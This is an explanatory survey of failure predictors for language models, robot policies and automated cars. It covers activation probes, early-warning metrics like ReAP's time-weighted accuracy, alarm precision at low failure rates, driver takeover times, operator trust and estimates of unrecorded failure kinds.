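The model answers "yes" whenever m is above zero. Suppose m is about 6 for valid conclusions and about 4 for invalid ones. The model would always answer "yes", even though m is higher for valid conclusions, and a cut-off at 5 would separate the two. The real results were roughly like this. The values of m had an AUROC of 89%, and moving the cut-off raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

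Most of the information that seemed hidden was therefore already in the output scores, so a predictor could use it without seeing the activations. The probe's advantage over m was 7.6 points in this model and only 0.8 points in a version with 8 billion parameters.

A language model's activations contain information about whether it will fail. Much of this information concerns how hard the question is, which another model can usually detect too. The language model may still give an overconfident answer because nothing forces its words to reflect this information. A separate predictor can learn to extract it from the activations by training on a record of right and wrong answers.

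However, no predictor can extract a signal that the system's activations don't contain. When Villuri and colleagues asked the model to follow long routes on a grid, which it could not do, the probe's AUROC was only 58%. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and a model need not represent that relation. A robot that misjudges the weight of a box may have no sign of the mistake in its activations until it lifts the box.

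All of these activation studies used open models, most of them small, and none of the tests described here used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the largest models contain more private information about their errors.

### Inside and outside on robots

On robots, the ranking of the three kinds of access changes from one test to the next. Huang and colleagues compared ActProbe with five predictors that read a policy's activations and with a training-free check of whether successive plans agree. The table gives AUROCs from the first quarter of each run. The "inside" column shows the best result among the five activation-based predictors in each row.

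| Policy and tasks | Best inside predictor | Plan agreement | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10, seen | 79.6% | 65.3% | 80.1% |
| π0, LIBERO-10, unseen | 62.8% | 65.2% | 71.4% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10, seen | 80.9% | – | 76.3% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10, unseen | 67.9% | – | 73.8% |
| GR00T, RoboCasa, seen | 74.2% | 73.6% | 77.4% |
| GR00T, RoboCasa, unseen | 70.3% | 73.8% | 76.3% |
| π0.5, short RoboCasa tasks, seen | 74.9% | 62.3% | 70.0% |
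| π0.5, short RoboCasa tasks, unseen | 73.1% | 66.0% | 73.8% |
| π0.5, long RoboCasa tasks, seen | 80.9% | 77.7% | 82.7% |

On seen tasks, the inside predictors won two of the five comparisons and came close in the other three. ActProbe won all four comparisons on unseen tasks, though by less than a point with π0.5. It also received the instruction and a clock as inputs, so its lead does not come from the movements alone. Plan agreement beat every inside predictor on unseen tasks with π0 and GR00T, but did much worse than they did with π0.5. In the original *SAFE* tests, which used whole runs, *SAFE* beat plan agreement on average.

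The choice of inside predictor also mattered, since four of the five were best or tied for best among them in at least one row. An engineer would have to choose one in advance, so the column slightly overstates the benefit of inside access.

Adding a check on the camera input did not help much either. FIPER, an existing method that combines such a check with disagreement among resampled plans, reached 67.0% on seen and 71.0% on unseen RoboCasa tasks with π0.5, compared with 69.7% and 72.1% for ActProbe.

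Access to activations also does not make up for poor failure data. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), predictors that worked well in simulation had AUROCs of only 70% and 60% on two small sets of real attempts, with margins of error that included chance. Small samples don't fully explain these results, because the median AUROC was still between 86% and 100% when the researchers cut the simulated data for OpenVLA to the same size. They point to the operator, who stopped failing attempts so early that only about two seconds of each recording came after the failure began.

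Engineers can combine sources. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) checks whether a policy's plans agree and measures how far its last-layer activations are from those produced by its training data, so it can also catch failures in which the movements look consistent.

### When the monitored system changes

A predictor that reads the system's internal activations is tied to one version of that system. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight it learned for that activation. In a separately trained network, activation number 12 represents something else, so the old weight is useless. The new network may also have a different number of activations. A small update may shift the activations only slightly, but engineers cannot know this without new runs and new failure labels.

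Predictors that read only the system's output transfer more easily to other models. Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on GR00T and applied it to π0.5 without retraining, where it achieved AUROCs of 58.1% to 70.2% across six kinds of task. These results are better than chance, but the lowest would be of little use for an alarm.

Ghasemabadi and Niu report a better transfer between language models of the same family. Gnosis, trained on Qwen3-1.7B, judged mathematics answers from the 4-billion-parameter version with an AUROC of 93%, against 96% for a copy trained on that version. But the two models have activations of different sizes, so Ghasemabadi and Niu presumably ran the larger model's answers through the smaller model and gave Gnosis the smaller model's activations. If so, Gnosis had no access to the internals of the model that wrote the answers, and its AUROC was only three points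 lower than the copy's.

Even a predictor without access to the system's internals can become outdated, because its failure labels come from an earlier version of the system. For language models, a change in prompt wording can make an alarm threshold wrong. When Villuri and colleagues varied the prompts and answer words for five models, the values of m rose and fell together. Accuracy changed sharply but the ranking changed much less, so resetting the threshold is enough in such cases.

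Training the monitored model to predict itself is riskier. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, and this changed the behaviour, so the models had partly learned to predict how they behaved before the training. A separate predictor avoids this problem and can learn from more than one system. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight language models. It reached an AUROC of 87.6% on Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight and comes from a different family. A predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record, with about an eighth as many examples, reached 85.3%.

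## How early is the warning, how often is it right, and can a person use it?

Suppose a robot arm drops a cup at step 60 of an attempt that may last 220 steps. A monitor whose failure score rises at step 50 has predicted the failure, but one whose score rises at step 200 has only recognised it afterwards. The usual scoring rule, as in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, counts both as correct detections because it accepts an alarm at any step of a failed run. AUROCs over whole runs, such as those reported for *SAFE*, also do not show whether the alarm came before the failure.

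In simulated tests, a monitor can raise its alarm late and still count as detecting the failure. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, failed runs of OpenVLA continued to the step limit, and 64% to 66% of their frames came after the failure began. One monitor caught 99% of the failures with 3% false alarms, but its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began. On the real robot, only 9% to 14% of the frames came after that point.

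### What a clock can achieve

As with ActProbe's clock, a monitor can look accurate just because successful runs end sooner than failed ones. All 262 failures that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recorded lasted the full 220 steps, and a score that only counted steps had an AUROC of 100%. One of their real monitors, which measures how long the robot's hand has stayed almost still, had an AUROC of 97.9% over whole runs but 63.7% over only the early part of each run.

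*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared published monitors with such a clock. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing gets 50%. On PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the clock scored 97.1% and FIPER, which checks both images and plans, scored 71.2%. The researchers then recorded 816 new runs of another policy. The clock scored 50% when every run lasted equally long and 96.5% when successful runs stopped at the moment of success, with nothing else changed.

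*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) borrows one remedy from medical statistics, which is to compare only runs still in progress at a given step. These runs have all lasted equally long, so elapsed time can't help predict which will fail. The drawback is that late in the run, the only successes left are the slow ones. When Li and colleagues compared runs this way at a quarter of the time limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 53% to 67% on the four tasks with enough runs, compared with 66% to 85% over whole runs. On PushT, it was no longer clearly better than chance.

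The other remedy is to give an alarm more credit the earlier it comes.

### ReAP: scoring the next movement before the robot makes it

A camera image can look normal even when the robot's next movement will ruin the task. *ReAP* describes a monitor for this situation. It has two networks, a detector that scores the current image and a predictor that scores the likely result of the next movements.

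The detector starts from a general-purpose image network, whose weights stay fixed. A smaller trained network condenses the image features into a list of 256 numbers, z_t, and a last layer turns this list into a failure score. The training labels need only the outcome of each run. Every moment of a successful run gets the label 0, and in a failed run of T steps the label rises steadily:

y_t = t / (T − 1)

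Halfway through a failed run, the label is about 0.5. This is a crude guess, since a failure may come suddenly, but it avoids labeling the first, normal-looking images as complete failures.

The researchers then freeze the detector and train the predictor. The predictor takes z_t and the next H movements the robot policy proposes, and estimates the detector's list after those movements, ẑ_{t+H}. The detector's last layer scores this estimate as it would score a list computed from a real image. During training, the actual later image is available, so the predictor learns from the difference between ẑ_{t+H} and the list the detector computes from that image. It also learns from the failure label for that moment.

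Suppose a gripper hovers above the rim of a plate. The current image resembles images from many successful runs, so it scores 0.2. The proposed movement presses down on the rim, and the predicted list resembles those from runs in which a plate tipped over, so it scores 0.8. If that score is above the predictor's threshold, the alarm sounds before the gripper moves. Either network can raise the alarm, and each has its own threshold, set using held-out successful runs.

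The main measure in *ReAP* is balanced time-weighted accuracy:

½ × [ (1/N_fail) Σ (1 − t_i/T_i) + N_quiet/N_succ ]

The sum covers the failed runs with an alarm, where t_i is the step of the first alarm and T_i is the length of the run. N_fail and N_succ are the numbers of failed and successful runs, and N_quiet is the number of successful runs without an alarm. An alarm 30% of the way through a failed run counts as 0.7, and a missed failure counts as 0. A monitor scores 0.5 if it never sounds an alarm or if it always sounds one at the first step.

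The simulated tests covered four combinations of policy and task set. On average, ReAP had a time-weighted accuracy of 0.708 and a balanced accuracy of 0.800. Its first alarm came on average 0.405 of the way through a failed run, with missed failures counted as 1. It had the highest time-weighted accuracy of the tested methods in each setting.

This measure reduces but does not remove the advantage of waiting. In the FIPER tests, Li and colleagues found that a clock with a normally chosen threshold never significantly beat FIPER on time-weighted accuracy, but a clock with the best possible alarm time would have beaten it on two of the five tasks.

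### How much the forecast adds

*ReAP* shows that its predictor depends on the proposed movements. Replacing the movements with zeros and retraining the predictor lowered its time-weighted accuracy with OpenVLA from 0.683 to 0.520. Giving the original trained predictor movements from another run of the same task lowered its accuracy to 0.618.

The drop to 0.520 exaggerates how much the movements help, though. The detector scored 0.671 by itself without receiving any movements. A predictor without movements could have come close to that by forecasting no change, so its low score probably reflects a problem in training. It is more useful to compare the detector's 0.671 with 0.683 for the predictor and 0.701 for the two together. With OpenVLA, the predictor forecasts only one movement ahead. With π0, time-weighted accuracy stayed between 0.736 and 0.755 for forecasts of 1 to 30 movements.

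The rising labels made a much bigger difference. The detector's first alarm came on average 95% of the way through a failed run with yes-or-no labels, but 45% of the way through with rising labels. SAFE's simpler version also gave earlier alarms with rising labels, but its balanced accuracy fell from 0.797 to 0.687.

On a real two-armed robot, the researchers trained a separate monitor for each of three tasks and tested it on 40 runs per task.

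| Task | Robot's success rate | ReAP, time-weighted | Best other method, time-weighted | ReAP, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding cloth | 60% | 0.603 | 0.624 (SAFE) | 0.713 |
| Stacking plates | 75% | 0.818 | 0.801 (SAFE) | 0.900 |
| Picking up cubes | 50% | 0.718 | 0.668 (FIPER) | 0.800 |

With 40 runs, the differences on the first two tasks are too small to mean much. The robot ignored the alarms so that all methods could be compared on the same runs. The test therefore cannot show whether responding to a warning would have prevented any failures.

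These methods run fast enough for practical use. The detector takes about 10 milliseconds per image. The predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the policy takes to plan its movements. FIPER, which samples many alternative plans, takes 225 milliseconds including the policy.

### Early alarms against accurate ones

For two of the simulated settings, *ReAP* also reports how many failures each method caught and how long before or after the start of the failure its alarms came. These times are approximate because a vision-language model estimated the start of each failure from the recorded images. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the balanced accuracy and the number of failures caught. The Diff-DAgger method treats a policy's uncertainty about its own movements as a warning.

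| Policy and method | Failures caught | False alarms | Average alarm time, relative to onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, Diff-DAgger | 99% | 93% | 12.0% of the run before |
| π0, SAFE | 84% | 11% | 1.9% after |
| π0, FIPER | 85% | 12% | 17.7% after |
| π0, ReAP | 78% | 5% | 4.5% before |
| OpenVLA, SAFE | 49% | 12% | 5.0% after |
| OpenVLA, FIPER | 68% | 7% | 48.7% after |
| OpenVLA, ReAP | 81% | 27% | 8.1% before |

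Diff-DAgger's alarms come earliest because it raises one in almost every run, successful or not, so its early alarms don't predict failure. FIPER has the opposite problem with OpenVLA. It raises few false alarms, but its average alarm comes half a run too late.

ReAP does better than either, and its warning time is more convincing with π0 than with OpenVLA. Failed runs last 535 steps, so the 4.5% lead with π0 is about 24 steps of warning, with few false alarms. With OpenVLA the warning is about 43 steps, but more than a quarter of successful runs also triggered an alarm, so some of the early alarms in failed runs may be false alarms that happened to come before a failure.

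Huang and colleagues suggest first setting the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and the latest time an alarm is still useful, then choosing the monitor that best detects failures within those limits. Both limits depend on how often the robot fails and what happens after an alarm.

### How often is an alarm right?

Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a run with an alarm really is a failure:

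P(failure | alarm) = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

The numerator is the share of all runs with a correct alarm, and the denominator is the share with any alarm. With d = 90% and f = 5%, the result depends almost entirely on p.

| Share of runs that fail | Correct alarms per 100,000 runs | False alarms per 100,000 runs | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 14% | 12,600 | 4,300 | 74.6% |
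| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 26.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

Most published experiments belong in the upper rows. The simulated policies in *ReAP* failed in 20% to 52% of runs. Its test set for π0 contained 60 failures in 150 runs, or 40%, although the policy failed only about 20% of the time. The stronger policies that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested failed in 11% and 14% of runs.

A robot that fails this often is not ready for regular work. Public failure rates for robots in commercial use are hard to find, but takeovers on real streets give a rough comparison. The trainee remote drivers whom Hans and Adamy studied had one takeover for every 78 km. At an average of 40 km/h, that is one takeover in about 700 ten-second stretches of driving. If a monitor flagged 90% of the stretches with a takeover and 5% of those without one, about 2.5% of its alarms would be correct. The share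 would be lower with experienced drivers, who should need fewer takeovers.

False alarms are hard to tolerate when a predictor runs continuously. The BMW predictor that warned seven seconds ahead had a false-alarm rate of just under 15%. If that rate held throughout ordinary driving, the warning would be on for almost nine minutes of an uneventful hour.

If one run in a thousand fails, the false-alarm rate must be below about 0.09% for at least half of the alarms to be right. With n held-out successful runs, the simple conformal method can guarantee a false-alarm rate no lower than 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing 0.09% takes about 1,100 runs. *ReAP* used 50 or fewer per setting, enough to guarantee a rate of about 2% at best.

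### When is an alarm worth acting on?

A low share of correct alarms is acceptable if checking is cheap and failure is expensive. A smoke detector that usually reacts to toast is still worth having. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked out this trade for a simple response, in which every alarm stops the robot, resets the scene and starts a new attempt. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful run at 0.1. Acting on alarms then pays off only if the false-alarm rate is below

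f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d·S / K

Here S is the average saving from stopping a doomed run early, and K is the total loss from interrupting a good one. For OpenVLA-OFT, a newer version of OpenVLA, 13.7% of runs failed. The monitor that checks for a motionless hand caught 87.9% of these failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Stopping there saves 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets (S), while a false alarm loses the equivalent of about 1.24 resets (K). The break-even false-alarm rate is 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24, or about 1%. The monitor's rate was 7.25%, so stopping runs on its alarms would have lost more than it saved.

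In the two main settings, even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would stop reducing cost if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0% to 3.3%. With thresholds chosen to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response never triggered an alarm on the test runs. A monitor modelled on SAFE reduced cost in some tests of a deliberately weakened policy, with the largest saving where 34% of runs failed.

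These results depend on the assumed costs. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, so an early stop saved only time. If failures broke glasses or hurt people, S would be much larger and more false alarms would be tolerable.

A gentler response than resetting the scene also helps. The robot could pause, open its gripper if necessary, back away and try again. This reduced the added penalty of acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but there was still no clear gain over ignoring them. The main obstacle was that alarms came too late. In 33 of 66 failed runs, there was a point at which the robot still had at least an even chance of succeeding with this manoeuvre. The last such point was typically at step 64, while the average alarm came after step 128.

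Automatic recovery can work when the failures are familiar and repairable. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a system that packed reels on a real robot in 40 trials. It detected 15 of 18 failures, recovered from 13 of them and completed 35 trials. It never triggered a recovery by mistake, but so few trials could easily miss a false-alarm rate of several percent.

### How long does a driver need?

If a person is meant to take over after a warning, the warning has to come early enough for them to understand the situation and act. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how people take over from automated cars, and defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the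 averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers react fairly quickly and a few take much longer, so a system designed for the average driver gives the slow ones too little time.

Drivers also need more time after they first touch the wheel. From ten experiments that recommended a warning time, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average further margin of 6 seconds, almost nine seconds in total. The individual recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds.

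The BMW predictor's seven-second warning is therefore borderline. After an average reaction, the driver has about 4.3 seconds left, slightly more than the 4-second minimum that one of the reviewed studies found for an acceptable collision rate. But other studies in the review concluded that drivers still have a poor grasp of the situation after seven seconds, and that this may be too little time for most people in real traffic. Forecasts of perception errors give even less warning. TRIM's longest was 2.5 seconds, which is shorter than the average takeover time.

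A longer warning is not always better. Drivers who see no danger yet may take a very early request for a false alarm and decide not to respond. In most of the experiments, drivers had reason to believe the requests. A driver who knows that most warnings are false may check the road before acting, which uses up some of the warning time.

With robot arms, a person can have even less time to respond. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) gives separate credit for alarms before the failure. On its real robot, more than half of all failures were failed grasps, which came on average 4.7 seconds after the start of the run. A predictor has to use part of that time to collect some evidence, so the person has only the remainder to respond.

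### Failures without a warning

Every predictor misses some failures, and the driver then has to notice them without a warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied such silent failures with 48 drivers in a simulator. Each driver faced six hazards that the automated car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and never received a takeover request.

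A display projected onto the road view showed one group of drivers boxes around the objects the car had detected, a second group the car's planned path, and a third group both. A fourth group had no display. A driver could notice that a pedestrian had no box, or that the planned path ran through a pedestrian.

Drivers took over in time in 85.5% of the recorded events, on average 1.1 seconds before the end of the event. This lead was about 0.6 seconds shorter at night than by day, and about a second shorter with hidden hazards than with visible ones.

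The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time, but they seem to have helped indirectly. Drivers who saw the boxes reported better awareness of the situation, and those who reported better awareness took over more successfully. However, drivers rated their awareness after each event, so avoiding a crash may have raised their ratings. With 12 drivers per display, the study could also have missed moderate effects.

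Showing drivers more information was not clearly better. Those who saw both the boxes and the path reported less awareness than those who saw only the boxes. They trusted the car more than drivers without a display did, but higher trust is of doubtful benefit when the car is about to crash.

### Do people stop watching?

Psychologists distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means carrying on with something else while it is silent. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, and in some experiments they reduce reliance too. Alarms that fail to sound mainly reduce reliance, so people start checking for themselves and have less attention for their other tasks.

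A failure predictor for a system that rarely fails encourages operators to develop the bad habit of ignoring its alarms and trusting its silence. In the example with one failure per thousand runs, fewer than 2% of the alarms are right, while silence is right 99.99% of the time. Even without a predictor, assuming that a run will succeed would be right 99.9% of the time, so the operator's trust in silence is no evidence that the predictor works.

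Alarms that miss some events can still help. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, four groups used alarm systems whose reliability ranged from 68.75% to 93.75%. All four did better at the monitoring task than a group without alarms. However, the group with the least reliable alarm had to work harder for this benefit and did relatively worse on a second task. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 people an imperfect threat-detection aid to use while they also did a tracking task. As the participants gained experience, they scored better, but they also complied with the aid more and relied on it more.

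Experiencing a failure makes drivers more watchful, but only briefly. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people used an automated car in a simulator and could watch videos on the way. During one drive, the car twice swerved strongly towards the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers immediately watched the road more, then less again as soon as the swerving stopped. The researchers had expected a gradual return. Trust fell at once and then recovered fully.

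*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether warnings make drivers stop watching. In two simulator studies, 45 people drove the same city route five times in a car that steered and braked by itself. In the first study, the car handled everything except a failure that came without warning. In the second, it also reached known limits, where it asked the driver to take over, then switched off four seconds later. The researchers thought these requests might remind drivers of the car's limits, or teach them to wait for the next request.

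The reminder seems to have been stronger. The requests kept drivers' trust closer to what the car could do, helped them keep watching, and improved their interventions. Even so, a worrying number of drivers responded critically late or badly to failures that came without warning, even though a camera system tracked their gaze and warned them when they looked away for too long.

This is evidence against the worry that any warning makes people careless. It is weaker than evidence from a single randomised experiment, because the two conditions were separate studies with different participants. The requests were also always followed by a real switch-off, and drivers would learn to respond very differently to a learned predictor that is wrong most of the time.

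## Can a record of past failures cover new conditions in principle?

Some failures come without warning because the predictor learned from a record that contains nothing similar. One simple argument is that no record can cover conditions absent from it.

### The argument from coverage

Training adjusts a predictor until its scores match the failure labels in the record. If all the recorded examples come from dry and rainy days, two predictors can give the same score to every recorded input but differ on a frozen road, where one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9. Both fit the record equally well, so without a further assumption the record provides no reason to prefer either. A trained network will still produce some score on ice, but that score depends on the network's design and on chance in training.

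*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (Koopman, 2026) uses a similar example. A road that is damp after rain lies between the dry and wet training examples, and a system might arbitrarily treat it as either. A frozen or flooded road lies so far outside them that there may be no basis for extrapolating to it. New combinations of ordinary things are harder to notice. A car should stop and later drive on when a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, but when a road worker is holding up a stop sign on a loose pole, it should wait until the worker turns the sign round. The training data includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may not show the difference between these two situations.

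TUM acknowledges in a press release that the BMW predictor works only "if the situations were seen before". TUM also says there that the predictor finds situations the car's own models have not yet identified. The two statements are compatible because the safety drivers had already identified those situations when they took over.

The argument shows only that the record does not determine the score in new conditions. The score could still be right. All learning from examples relies on some assumption about how new cases resemble old ones, so a failure predictor's reliability in new conditions depends on which assumption it needs and how often that assumption holds.

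### What is missing even when nothing changes

A record of past failures is incomplete even for the conditions in which engineers collected it. They can estimate statistically how incomplete it is, provided that the next failure comes from the same mix as the recorded ones. BMW's record has about 2,600 failures.

Suppose a particular failure mode, such as failing to see a fallen power line, makes up a share q of all failures. The chance that it is absent from n independent failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

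q ≈ 3/n.

If a failure mode is absent from a record of n failures, we can say with 95% confidence that it accounts for less than about 3/n of all failures. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 2,600 failures the limit is 0.12%, or one failure in 867.

That limit applies only to one failure mode chosen in advance. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) distinguishes the probability of one unobserved event from the total probability of all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 rare failure modes, each responsible for one failure in 10,000. Each is far below the limit, but together they cause 10% of all failures. About 77% of these modes would be absent from the record, so about 7.7% of future failures would be of an unrecorded kind.

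The Good-Turing estimate addresses this total. It comes from the work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing on the German Enigma cipher, and gives the chance that the next failure is of a new kind as

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / n.

If 260 of the 2,600 failures were the only examples of their kinds in the record, the estimate would be 260/2,600, or 10%. This works because a failure removed from the record at random would have a 10% chance of being the only one of its kind, and therefore new to the rest of the record. The next failure should have nearly the same chance of being a new kind if it comes from the same mix.

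*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error is at most about 0.618/n, which means a typical error of no more than 1.5 percentage points for a record of this size. That is accurate enough to distinguish 10% from 20%, but not 0.01% from 0.1%.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose the same estimate for software that is about to go on sale. The estimate, which they call a conservative upper bound, is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of the simulated samples.

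Driving records also violate the assumption that failures are independent. If a test car passes the same badly placed road sign every morning, one unusual problem may produce 12 recorded takeovers. The problem then no longer counts as a kind of failure seen only once, so the estimate comes out too low.

### What counts as a kind of failure?

The Good-Turing estimate depends on how finely we divide failures into kinds. "Missed pedestrian" may have 300 examples, while "missed pedestrian in a yellow raincoat at dusk" has one.

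In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) measured this effect using motion sensors worn by two people. They sorted 1,533 short recordings into 14 kinds by activity alone. Adding sensor tilt made 44 kinds, and adding movement intensity made 78. The share of the data in kinds with few examples rose each time. With a much finer division, about 95% of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. This calculation leaves out kinds with no examples, so the true share would be higher. A large gap in coverage therefore doesn't require any distribution shift.

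Their cut-off of five examples is also more realistic for a failure predictor than the usual cut-off of one, because a network can learn little from a single example. The Good-Turing estimate counts a kind of failure as covered after one example, so the share of failures in the BMW-sized record that the predictor has had little chance to learn is probably well above 10%.

Which failures count as the same kind depends on the predictor. If a predictor trained on failures involving pedestrians in dark coats also predicts failures involving pedestrians in yellow coats, they are the same kind. Otherwise they are separate kinds, even if an engineer would group them together.

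### When the mix of failures changes

Both calculations assume that the next failure comes from the same mix as the recorded ones, which is no longer true after a distribution shift. Suppose that trams cause one failure in 10,000 in the city where the record was made, and one in five in a city with tracks on every main street. If the record contains no tram failures, at least 20% of failures in the second city will be of an unrecorded kind. The calculation that gave 10% will still give 10%, because it uses the old record. The rule of three's limit of 0.12% also applies only to the first city.

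Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe their estimate as a snapshot, valid for the current software and for users like those who tested it. Each repair changes the software and has a predictable effect on the faults that remain.

Suppose 90% of failures are of known kinds and 10% of unknown kinds, and engineers fix nine tenths of the known ones. The table shows how this changes an initial set of 100 failures. Its last row is for a predictor that catches 80% of known failures and no unknown ones.

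| | Before repairs | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of known kinds | 90 | 9 |
| Failures of unknown kinds | 10 | 10 |
| Share of unknown kinds | 10% | 53% |
| Detection rate | 72% | 38% |

The car is much safer, with 19 failures instead of 100, but the predictor's detection rate has almost halved, although the predictor hasn't changed. As engineers make better use of the record to repair the car, the remaining failures resemble the recorded ones less.

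Repairs can also expose failures that could not happen before. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a defect to a closed door, since users cannot reach the defects behind it until it is fixed. They argue that those hidden defects cannot affect more users than the first defect did. That is true, but the limit is weak if the first defect was common. For example, if a car stops at every set of roadworks and engineers fix this, it can then fail inside the roadworks in ways that no earlier drive could have recorded. A takeover hides later failures in the same way.

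How much safer a system becomes when engineers fix the failures they observe depends on how many kinds of failure there are. Koopman (2018), in slides for a NASA workshop, compares two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles. The first car can meet 100 kinds of surprise. A billion test miles reveal each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers fix them all. The second can meet 100,000 kinds, each once per 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals only 1% of these, and fixing that 1% raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

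The Good-Turing estimate would distinguish these two cars. Each produces about 1,000 surprises in the test. For the car with 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would be the only one of its kind, so the estimate would be close to zero. For the other car, about 990 would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be about 99%.

Which car is closer to reality is an empirical question. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a blog post by Koopman, warns only that rare surprises *could* make it impossible to rely on driving until the car fails and then fixing the fault. By 2026 Koopman was more definite, writing that companies had spent tens of billions of dollars before realising that there are too many rare cases to catch them all. But a car does not need to handle every rare case to be safe enough. Koopman agrees that the relevant question is how much risk remains from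 the cases engineers have not dealt with.

### Counting failures and counting harm

A record that covers 90% of failures may cover much less than 90% of the harm. Suppose one failure in 10,000 is a disaster that does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary failure. These disasters then cause about half of all harm, but a record of 2,600 failures has a 77% chance of containing none of them.

Pal and colleagues propose a version of their measure that weights each kind by its consequences:

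B* = Σ P(x) · w(x), summed over the kinds x with too few examples.

P(x) is how common a kind of failure is, and w(x) is the harm it does. The formula defines the right quantity, but w(x) is unknown for a failure nobody has seen. Using the average harm of the kinds seen once does not help much, because a very rare disaster will usually be absent from those too.

Recording disasters directly takes an enormous amount of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove their safety, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than this. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating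 the death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

These figures concern proving safety before cars go into mass use. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025) points out that whether a fleet already operating on a large scale has proved safe enough is a different question. With 2,000 cars driving at the same pace, 275 million miles takes about seven and a half months. Estimating the rate of less severe events also takes less driving. Reported crashes happen 190 times per 100 million miles, and estimating their rate to within 20% takes 51 million miles.

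Training a failure predictor on disasters requires far more data than estimating how often they happen. Kuhn used 2,549 disengagements to build a failure predictor. At the death rate of human drivers, recording 2,549 deaths would take about 234 billion miles, roughly as much as all Americans drive in a month. No developer could accept that many deaths, even if the data were quick to collect.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe a further difficulty. When critical events are very rare, most of the data contain almost no information about them, and the rest adds noise. A network learns by repeatedly estimating, from a batch of examples, which way to adjust its weights. Liu and Feng compare the variance of this estimate when it uses all moments of driving, σ₁², with the variance when it uses only the critical ones, σ₂². If ρ is the share of critical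 moments, then

σ₁² ≥ σ₂² / ρ.

If one moment in a million is critical, an estimate from all the data has at least a million times the variance of an estimate from the critical moments alone. This result assumes that ordinary moments contribute nothing on average, and that the size of a moment's contribution is unrelated to whether it is critical. These assumptions suit a controller learning to avoid crashes better than a failure predictor, which needs ordinary moments to learn when not to raise an alarm. Selecting the critical moments reduces the noise but doesn't add examples, so a million recorded moments would still contain only about one.

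### New failures with familiar warning signs

A new situation can give the predictor a familiar input. Sunlight reflected off a glass building over-exposes a drone's camera image much as low sun in a forest does. A robot handed an unfamiliar tool may switch back and forth between two plans, as it did before dropping familiar cups. ActProbe uses the planned movements as input, not the tool's appearance, so its input can resemble those that preceded past failures even when the tool is new to the robot policy.

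This is the best reply to the argument from coverage, and it can be stated exactly. Let s be the signal that the predictor reads, such as image brightness or the disagreement between plans. The predictor carries over to new conditions if

P(failure | s) is the same in the old and new conditions,

and if the record contains the values of s that occur in the new ones. The predictor then needs examples of the precursors, meaning the warning signs that come before failures, and not of every cause. A thousand rare causes might act through ten common precursors. If so, the record could be nearly complete for the predictor's purposes even though most causes are missing from it.

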